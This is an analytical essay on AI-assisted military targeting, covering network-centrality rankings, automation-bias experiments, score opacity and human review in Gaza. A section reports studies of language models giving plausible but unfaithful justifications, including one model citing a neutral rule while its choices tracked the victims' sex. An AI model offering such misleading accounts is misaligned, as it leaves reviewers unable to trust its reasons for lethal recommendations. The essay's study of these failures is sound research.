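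A group can also become more violent after a loss. Jordan attributes four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people to the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker. Such retaliation needs only a few people, so even a badly damaged organisation may manage it. Johnston cites Daniel Byman's observation that Israel's wider campaign of targeted killings made Hamas's attacks less deadly but more numerous. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the commander aimed to make attacks less deadly or less frequent.

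### Watching or striking

A planner therefore needs, along with the score, a forecast of what the person does for the group, who could take over, how long that would take and what visible change should follow, such as fewer bombs within a month. Staff can also add likely replacement ties to the map and recalculate the scores. If one plausible phone call between D and E would undo the effect of removing X, they have good reason to look for another target or to act against several people at once. After a strike, they can compare the forecast with events, and they need to rebuild the map before using its scores again.

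The effect of targeting leaders also depends on the group's age. Price recommends targeting them early in a group's life and considering a shift of resources to other methods as the group nears twenty years old. A staff that has only just gathered enough data to rank an old group's members may be targeting its leaders when this is least likely to work.

The position that gives someone a high betweenness score can also make them a valuable source of intelligence. If X carries every message between the two groups, watching X could reveal when they are planning something and whom they trust. Killing X ends that access, and the call from D to E may be on a phone that nobody is monitoring. Capturing someone instead can preserve some of their value as a source. Johnston notes that Italian authorities used intelligence from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, to dismantle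 the rest of it.

Watching is also risky, because the group may carry out an attack in the meantime or the person may disappear. The case for striking is strongest when an attack is close, the person is hard to replace and staff have little more to learn from watching him. A courier whose cousin could take over the route tomorrow is usually worth following before any strike, particularly if he might lead to the bomb-maker.

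## Automation bias and how strongly it affects military users

Even when the software ranks a courier as the top target, a planner who knows that the courier's cousin could take over his route can pass him over, provided the planner treats the ranking as one piece of evidence among several. Many legal and ethical writers expect people to defer to the software instead, until their approval is only a formality. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that this assumption is becoming conventional wisdom although nobody yet knows whether it holds in practice. Experiments on civilians, cadets and serving personnel have found anything from heavy over-reliance to none.

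### Mistakes people can make with a ranked list

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, defines two kinds of error that automation bias can lead to. In an error of commission, people follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, which sometimes comes from their own observations. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

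Suppose a program ranks 200 suspected insurgents, and staff have time to examine the top 20. The man ranked fourth left the group two years ago, and a report in his file mentions it. If staff approve him because of his rank, they make an error of commission. A bomb-maker with only two recorded contacts ranks 60th. If an analyst has a report about him but never raises it because he is below the cut-off, that is an error of omission. A missing warning can also lead to an error of omission. If the program usually marks protected buildings, staff may overlook the ambulances in a photograph of a house that became a clinic last month but has not been marked.

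An article in War on the Rocks (2026) uses the term "automation bias" more narrowly, for a commander who sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the recommended one. It treats options that never appear as a separate problem. The bomb-maker case could be either. If staff can scroll down the list or have other reports about him, more vigilance would help. If the program displays only 20 names and nobody has other information, the fault lies with whoever set the cut-off.

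Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject automated advice that is right or better than their own judgement. Staff might skip the software's second-ranked person, an accountant, because he looks harmless, even though the software has a good record with such people.

Confirmation bias, a preference for evidence that fits an existing belief, does not require trust in software. An analyst convinced that a shopkeeper is a courier may cite the software's ranking as proof if it places him ninth, but would blame missing data if it placed him 90th. The interpretation of Amanullah's phone calls in Takhar may be a real example.

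An officer may doubt a name on the software's target list and approve it anyway because standing orders require him to work down the list. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, attribute such errors to the senior people who set the procedure rather than to a bias in the officer. Warning this officer about automation bias would achieve little, since he already doubts the recommendation but isn't permitted to act on that doubt.

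### From cockpits to a survey in nine countries

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka drew attention to automation bias in the 1990s through research on aircraft cockpits. In 1996 they described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a shortcut people take instead of checking for themselves. For example, a pilot with a reliable engine alarm may stop reading the gauges. They could then shut down a healthy engine after a false alarm, or miss a failing one because no alarm sounded.

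Later experiments often used small American samples and rarely involved military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults instead, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. The survey worked as follows:

1. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and saw whether they were right.
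2. They identified ten more aircraft, five in easier pictures and five in harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.
3. After most answers they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Chance decided whether the advice was right.
4. Respondents kept their answer or changed it.

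Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, become overconfident in it once they know a little, and recognise its limits as they learn more.

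But changing an answer can be reasonable. Respondents averaged only 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept help from an adviser with "extensive testing and training". The advice was right only about half the time, but respondents could not have known that. They also did not consistently prefer machines. When the adviser was described as well tested, they changed their answers most often for a human, but when it was described as still in training, they did so most often for an AI.

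### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They had invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course and offered a very small amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

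The main analysis covered only advice from the AI, and only in the easier rounds, where respondents could check it against the picture and a guide.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

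The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct. The paper describes them as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, which is close to the 516 in the table.

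These percentages understate the risk because they include rounds in which the AI's advice was right, so nobody could follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore also analysed 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. This produced the estimates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). They are about twice the unadjusted figures, as expected if half the advice was wrong.

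Even the higher estimates seem to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was wrong and already matched the advice. If cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice, wrong advice would have changed about 11 per cent of their right answers.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. If half the advice was correct, cadets received correct AI advice in about 258 rounds and kept their answer in 229 of them, or nearly nine in ten. In most of those 229 rounds, they had probably already answered correctly and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but they acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The 44 and 45 per cent figures are therefore poor evidence of how often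 people rejected help they needed.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was supposedly well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Cadets changed their answers about as often with an AI adviser (6.5 per cent) as with a human one (6.1 per cent). Much apparent automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from any adviser that seems qualified.

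Kahn and colleagues suggest, but do not claim to have proved, that military education explains the cadets' better results. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the public. They also had a lower opinion of AI. Cadets who thought it less accurate than humans outnumbered those who thought it more accurate by 7 percentage points, whereas among the public those who thought it more accurate were ahead by 27 points.

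The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But the task also involves deciding whether to trust an AI, and by 2025 chatbots had given many people experience of AI mistakes. The adjustment for background in AI may not remove this difference.

### Simulated drone strikes

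*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance in a drone simulation. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

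In two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online, participants often reversed their identification when a robot disagreed with it. They did so 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online, even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online.

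Part of this drop occurred because the robot's advice was random. A robot that disagrees at random with people who are right 72 per cent of the time is wrong in 72 per cent of those disagreements. Software that was better than chance would disagree more often when the person was mistaken, so following it would do less harm and might help. The reversal rates are still striking, because participants followed the robot in most disagreements without knowing whether its advice was reliable.

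The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid that spoke and gestured, and in 65 per cent with a machine that only displayed its answer in a text box. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more, and in the laboratory, those who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

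Participants did not have to be soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military procedures. The researchers also did not include a human adviser for comparison, so a person's second opinion might have been just as persuasive.

These results conflict with those from West Point less than they appear to. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, which raises the percentage. Their participants also had only a fading memory to check the advice against, whereas the cadets and the public could compare it with a picture. Even the public followed wrong advice in only 18 per cent of the easier rounds, so being able to check the advice may matter more than being a cadet.

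### Trainee officers and serving personnel

Dobos and colleagues found no measurable reliance on image labels among 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. In 2024 the trainees watched video clips as if controlling a remote gun that protected a patrol, and decided whether to shoot a person who came into view. Some clips had labels imitating those of object-recognition software. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly.

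Accurate labels could have prevented many errors, since in one set of clips trainees did much worse when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. But Dobos and colleagues had warned them that labels might be wrong, which could have led them to ignore all labels. A sample of 81 could also have missed a moderate effect.

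In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied how 62 US cadets responded to advice on a moral choice. For three months, the cadets worked with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21, on command exercises that included validating targets. They then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised minimising total deaths, 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the human changed their choice. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

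This study cannot measure automation bias because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. Some cadets might also have changed their minds just because someone asked them again. But as at West Point, the near-identical rates suggest that advice from a machine is about as persuasive as the same advice from a person.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest study of serving personnel, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same work, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence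 officers than from software, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky writes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations. The comparison between human and software sources would not be enough to rule out the bias. If officers approved 70 of 100 mistaken recommendations when they came from human analysts and 55 of the same 100 when they came from software, they would be warier of the software but would still approve more than half its mistakes. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong and how often people approved them.

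Surveys of attitudes also do not settle how strongly automation bias affects military users. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. Their views matter because they may one day write the procedures for using it, but what they say about trust may differ from how they respond to a wrong recommendation.

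### Patriot and Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, including a British Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. They add that established practice favoured the automated settings.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

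Neither case isolates a single bias. If Patriot crews followed the automated settings because the army had taught them to, they erred at least partly by obeying procedure. The Vincennes crew may have rejected the computer's information because it did not fit the attack they expected. That would be confirmation bias rather than distrust of machines, and they might equally have ignored a human lookout. Kahn and colleagues also base their short account of the Vincennes on an earlier paper that Kahn co-wrote rather than on the Navy's investigation, so it is weak evidence about what the crew saw and believed.

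A general instruction to trust computers less would be risky. It might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to ignore correct information. Kahn and colleagues note that people also tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may draw attention away from the harm caused by aversion to automation. Rejecting a correct warning that a target is a school can be as bad as accepting a false report that it is a barracks.

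### Why a more accurate tool can be harder to supervise

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Frequent failures remind users to check. If the system is nearly always right, users may stop checking, and they have less practice at recognising errors.

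In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined that a robot was feeding their cat while they were on holiday. They could call to check on it, but only by giving up something more entertaining, such as a jungle trip. After several successful feedings, the robot failed. Each success makes the next check seem less worth the missed entertainment, although the cat depends on the robot as much as before.

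The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on both the tool and the person:

errors that get through = N × (1 − a) × (1 − c)

N is the number of recommendations, a is the share that are right, and c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. The following figures for 1,000 recommendations are invented.

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
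|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Improving the tool from 90 to 95 per cent halves its errors, but the reviewer misses 60 per cent of them instead of 20, so more get through. At 99 per cent the tool makes so few errors that even a careless reviewer lets fewer through. A more accurate tool therefore worsens the combined result only when the share of errors the reviewer misses grows faster than the number of errors shrinks.

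People show automation bias when they check a tool's recommendations less than the possible harm warrants. Checking a more accurate tool less often can be reasonable. If a tool is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer has to examine 100 recommendations on average to find one mistake, which would be a waste of time for film suggestions. For a decision to attack someone, even one error in 100 may justify a careful look at every case.

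Automation bias is especially dangerous when a tool's accuracy varies between places. If a program that finds vehicles is right 99 per cent of the time in open desert and 80 per cent in a city, staff who learned to rely on it in the desert may rely on it just as much in the city, and its average accuracy would not show them the difference.

### From aircraft silhouettes to rankings

In the aircraft experiments, an aircraft can be identified by the visible taper of its wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. A betweenness score has no such visible features, so an officer who doubts that someone should be ranked fourth would have to examine the ties behind the score and find out what the person does, which may take days. Wrong rankings are therefore probably harder to reject than wrong aircraft identifications.

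Direct evidence for this is limited. In the nine-country survey, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of each aircraft. The increase is small, but even those rounds showed most of each aircraft. The drone simulation is closer to a ranking because participants had nothing to check, but it tested their memory, not how they judged someone's importance.

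Respondents in both the aircraft and drone experiments also gave an answer before they saw any advice. Staff who open a ranked list see the program's answer first and may never form their own. Their reliance would then be hard to detect, because they would have no earlier answer to change. They might also repeat the program's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found in experiments that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors without it. An analyst who has spent a year with a program that favours well-connected people may likewise continue to favour them.

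Other differences between experiments and operations could make automation bias stronger or weaker in practice. Bode (2025) writes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the bias increases under the pressure and stress typical of war, which a 12-minute survey hardly reproduces. Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, whereas a tool in service should be wrong less often, so its users may be less alert. On the other hand, real decisions can harm people, and the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to follow software when the expected harm was high. Several people also normally review a real target, although they add little protection if each assumes that someone else has checked the ranking.

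The uncertainty is large enough to matter in practice. Suppose a tool wrongly nominates 50 people whom staff would have rejected on their own. If staff deferred to it as often as the cadets seem to have done, they would accept about 5 of the 50. At the rates in the drone simulation, they would accept about 30.

None of these experiments tested a ranked list, and the aircraft experiments could not detect omission errors because respondents who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. Ieva's simulated "virtual village" would suit such a test. One group of officers could choose targets from the intelligence files alone, while another also received a ranking that placed a harmless man near the top and the bomb-maker below the cut-off. The difference between the groups would show how often the ranking led officers to accept the harmless man or overlook the bomb-maker.

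## Why a priority score can be hard to question

An officer who suspects that a ranking has put a harmless man near the top needs to find out why he is there. The ranking is opaque if the officer cannot find out, and this can happen for at least five reasons. The model may be too complex to follow, or its owner may keep the code or weights secret. The officer may not know where the data came from, or what threshold a distant headquarters chose. The score may also combine several value judgements in one number.

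### Complexity and secrecy

A score can be opaque because its users lack technical knowledge or because of the scale and nature of machine learning, a distinction Jenna Burrell drew in *How the machine thinks* (2016). An officer who doesn't know the formula for betweenness can learn it in an afternoon. Training would help much less with HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), it contained nearly 4.5 million decision points across hundreds of decision trees. A reviewer could follow one suspect's path through one tree, but the prediction combined the results of all the trees.

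The NSA's SKYNET program also used a random forest. Its scores were informative, but even an analyst with full access to the program could not have turned the journalist Ahmad Zaidan's high score into a reason that a colleague could check, such as a meeting with a known courier.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that nobody could understand from those that people could understand only with more time or skill than they have. It adds that developers may retrain a model every few weeks or months, so they may replace a version before anyone has finished reviewing it.

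Secrecy is a separate problem, because the owner could end it. CSIS had to base part of its account of the Maven Smart System on unpublished Palantir documents. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), owners usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game the system. Gaming is a serious concern in war, since a courier who learned that changing SIM cards raised his score could stop changing them. That risk is a good reason to hide the weights from the enemy, but a poor one to hide them from the officer who has to review the score.

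### Unknown origins and thresholds

The formula for betweenness is simple and public, so anyone with the table of ties can confirm that X scores 16 in the nine-person network. But the calculation starts from a 1 in the cell for X and D and doesn't show why an analyst entered it. The score is 16 whether the two spoke on the phone 30 times, attended the same wedding, or were named together by an informant with a grudge. To question the score, a reviewer needs to know where the record of each tie came from, how old it is and who last checked it.

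*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that digital targeting strips targets of this context, so that how the system came to identify a target is "unknown and irrelevant". That seems too sweeping for a target with a full folder of intelligence. But the folder can also be wrong, as the record for the school in Minab apparently was, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

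A program that scores people from 0 to 1 needs a threshold above which it flags them, and the right threshold depends on how many false alarms a commander will accept to find one more courier. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, recommend that commanders prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. This is sensible, provided the people reviewing the flags know that the settings have changed.

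Suppose a program searches 10,000 people, of whom 100 are couriers. With a high cut-off score, it flags 100 people, including 50 couriers. Headquarters then lowers the cut-off, and the program flags 800 people, including 80 couriers. The chance that a flag is right has fallen from 50 to 10 per cent, but the flag looks the same on the reviewer's screen.

### Several judgements in one number

Many priority scores are weighted averages. Suppose staff rate a bridge and a radio station from 0 to 100 on their importance to the enemy, the urgency of acting and safety for civilians, where a higher safety rating means less expected harm. The program then calculates

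priority = (5 × importance + 3 × urgency + 2 × safety) ÷ 10

If someone raises the weight on safety from 2 to 3, the program divides by 11 instead of 10.

| Target | Importance | Urgency | Safety | Priority if safety has weight 2 | Priority if safety has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 90 | 60 | 30 | 69 | 65 |
| Radio station | 60 | 70 | 80 | 67 | 68 |

The bridge ranks first with the original weights, but the radio station overtakes it once the weight on safety passes 2.4. The screen displays each ranking as two whole numbers in order, and the two rankings look equally certain.

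With the original weights, one extra point of importance makes up for 2.5 fewer points of safety. Somebody chose that trade-off, and an officer who would reject it cannot do so if the screen shows only the scores of 69 and 67. The ratings are also estimates, and an error of 10 points in the bridge's importance would be enough to cancel its lead. Showing the three ratings and their weights would at least make clear that the choice between the targets depends largely on how much civilian safety counts.

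A hiring experiment offers some evidence that single scores discourage checking. Kupfer and colleagues gave 93 people a dashboard for choosing job candidates. Some saw one overall matching score, and others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that those with the single score checked less, although their decisions were no worse.

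When a language model proposes the targets, there may be no written weights to show how much each factor counts. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) compared several models as aids to military planning and found that the choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk in the strikes they suggested. A headquarters that switches to another supplier's model could therefore change how much civilian harm counts without anyone deciding to.

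### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

A common proposal is to have the software explain its recommendations. Supporters argue that people accept wrong recommendations because they cannot see the reasons, and would reject them if they saw that the reasons were bad. This works only if the explanation reflects the real basis of the recommendation, the mistake is visible in the explanation, and the user looks for it. Experiments cast the most doubt on the last condition.

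Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps marking suspicious areas of a mammogram improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the rest. In a hiring task with 1,403 participants, explanations did not offset the harm done by incorrect advice.

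Making explanations shorter or longer does not reliably solve this. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, simplistic explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. Complex explanations can overload people and make the advice harder to evaluate. Romeo and Conti warn that both kinds may increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

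The main exception comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who gave 731 people mazes to solve with AI help. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced over-reliance across their five studies only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze alone. For example, a person can quickly trace a path drawn through a large maze and will notice if it crosses a wall.

Many explanations of a network score would not help an officer find errors in the data behind it. For example, the explanation might be that X ranks first because X is the only link between two groups. An officer can confirm this from the diagram in seconds, but the diagram may be missing a tie, and the explanation would not help the officer find it. A list of the reports behind X's two ties, with their dates, would be more useful, because the officer could read them and judge whether they support the ties.

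Tools that prompt people to think for themselves have worked better. Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose substitute ingredients for meals. Some saw the AI's advice with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. Others received advice only on request, after a wait, or after giving their own answer. These three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than the explanations did. When the advice was right, people performed similarly with either approach. But participants liked and trusted the forcing designs less, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from them.

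Such designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Asking people for their own answer first also has drawbacks. Romeo and Conti report a study of radiologists and cardiologists in which doctors who judged a case before seeing the AI's opinion sometimes stuck with their first view, or later relied too much on the AI if it had agreed with them. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong.

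In Kupfer's hiring experiment, warning people that the system could make mistakes led them to check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. This is a concern for armed forces that rely on formal responsibility to ensure careful review. However, the evidence comes mostly from civilian work such as medicine and hiring, and none of the 35 experiments in Romeo and Conti's review involved ranking targets for attack. The review also left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their research on explanations.

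### Justifications written by language models

A language model can write a fluent justification for every entry on a target list. Probasco and colleagues warn that such models may fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. The main difficulty is that a justification can be convincing, and even true, without being the reason for the ranking. A model might rank a depot above a barracks because the report on the depot came first in its instructions, then write that the depot is vital to enemy supplies.

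*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it merely sounds reasonable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that models' explanations of their own decisions are faithful. Models lack access to the internal processes that produce their answers. Asking for an explanation may change the decision. And a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale because of bias or a tendency to produce answers that users want to hear.

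The experimental evidence is more favourable than these objections suggest. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient had heart disease:

1. The model gave an answer and an explanation.
2. A second model predicted how the first would answer a similar question, for instance about a patient of a different age. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it.
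3. The researchers compared both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

They measured the benefit of an explanation as the share of the possible improvement that it delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, it removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, depending on the model. The explanations therefore contained real information about how the models decided. But between 5 and 15 per cent of them were so misleading that all five predicting models predicted the next answer incorrectly.

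In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Anyone who read only the first answer would have thought the model had followed a neutral rule.

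Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied a task closer to ranking, in which small models chose among several candidates and named something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and had the model choose again, then repeated the test with an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. For one group of three models choosing among four candidates, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did. Three other models showed no clear difference. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile named in the complaint than to one the model had not mentioned, so some choices may have changed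 simply because the text had changed.

Stronger models may explain their decisions more faithfully, but the evidence conflicts. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading companies' models. There is also no settled way to measure faithfulness, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. Tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

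A written justification may also be less informative if a different model did the ranking. If Claude is only an interface within Maven, as Defense One suggests, any reasons it gave for a target's rank would concern another program's output. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were more informative than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. According to press reports summarised by The Decoder, the combined system also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. An officer who reads such reasoning may check the logic and overlook a false statement about the building. If the score is a weighted average, the program could instead display the ratings and weights that produced it.

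### Human analysts are opaque too

People also give tidy reasons for decisions they made on instinct. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics may hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects this argument, which it breaks into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks weak for targeting in particular, since a commander who cannot get a clear reason from either the analyst or the software has grounds to want more transparency from both.

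Expert intuition can also be hard to question. An experienced analyst may rank a courier fourth without being able to give the weights behind that judgement. Wood and Rebera consider judgement that can't be reduced to rules a strength, and argue that it can help people use opaque systems responsibly. In their example, a program flags someone as a threat, and a person reviewing the video sees that he is unarmed. But the reviewer succeeds because the video provides separate evidence, which a centrality score does not.

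The comparison is weaker for institutions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that people have put much effort into understanding how human decisions go wrong and building systems to deal with bias and opacity, while the study of algorithms' failings is less advanced. A program that overrates well-connected people also affects every list it produces, whereas an analyst with the same tendency affects only the files they handle.

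Staff can remove a doubtful link from the network data and run the software again, whereas an analyst asked to reconsider would remember the first answer and might defend it. Language models can vary from one run to the next, but with settings that removed the randomness, Rastogi's models repeated their original choice in all 1,264 reruns with unchanged inputs. A ranking program could therefore be easier to question than a colleague, provided the officer can see the records behind the score and is allowed to change them in a trial run.

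## Human review under time pressure in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Access to the records behind a score is of little use to an officer who has no time to read them or no permission to act on them. Armed forces that use targeting software usually answer critics by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Whether that approval is a judgement or a formality depends on four conditions:

1. The reviewer has enough time for the check that the decision needs. Rejecting a rock that a program has labelled as a truck takes seconds, but finding out what a man does for a living can take days.
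2. The reviewer has some information that does not come from the record under review. Reading the same database entry again adds nothing.
3. The reviewer can reject or postpone the target, and a junior analyst with a doubt has a way of getting it to whoever decides.
4. Staff record what they reject and why.

The record of rejections lets others check whether the review works. Given 1,000 recommendations from a tool that was 90 per cent accurate in tests, a reviewer who catches four in five mistakes will reject about 80. If the record shows only three rejections, either the list is far better than the tests suggested or the review is missing most of the errors. A low count alone doesn't prove the review is failing, because a careful reviewer of a nearly perfect list would also reject very few recommendations.

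### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two relevant systems in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender scores people, according to officers who used it.

In November 2023 the Israeli military's website described the Gospel as a source of recommendations for analysts. The stated goal was a complete match between what the machine recommended and what a person identified. A rising match rate could mean that the program was improving, or that analysts had stopped disagreeing with it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a machine introduced two years earlier had produced 100 targets a day, compared with 50 a year in the past, and that the military attacked half of them. Reviewers did not necessarily reject the other half, since a force may also leave a target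 alone because it has no aircraft to spare.

The main account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It looked for features common among known militants, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people.

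About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked several hundred of the marked names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to the armed groups. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The main check was whether the person was a man. One officer described having "zero added value as a human" and spending about 20 seconds on a target.

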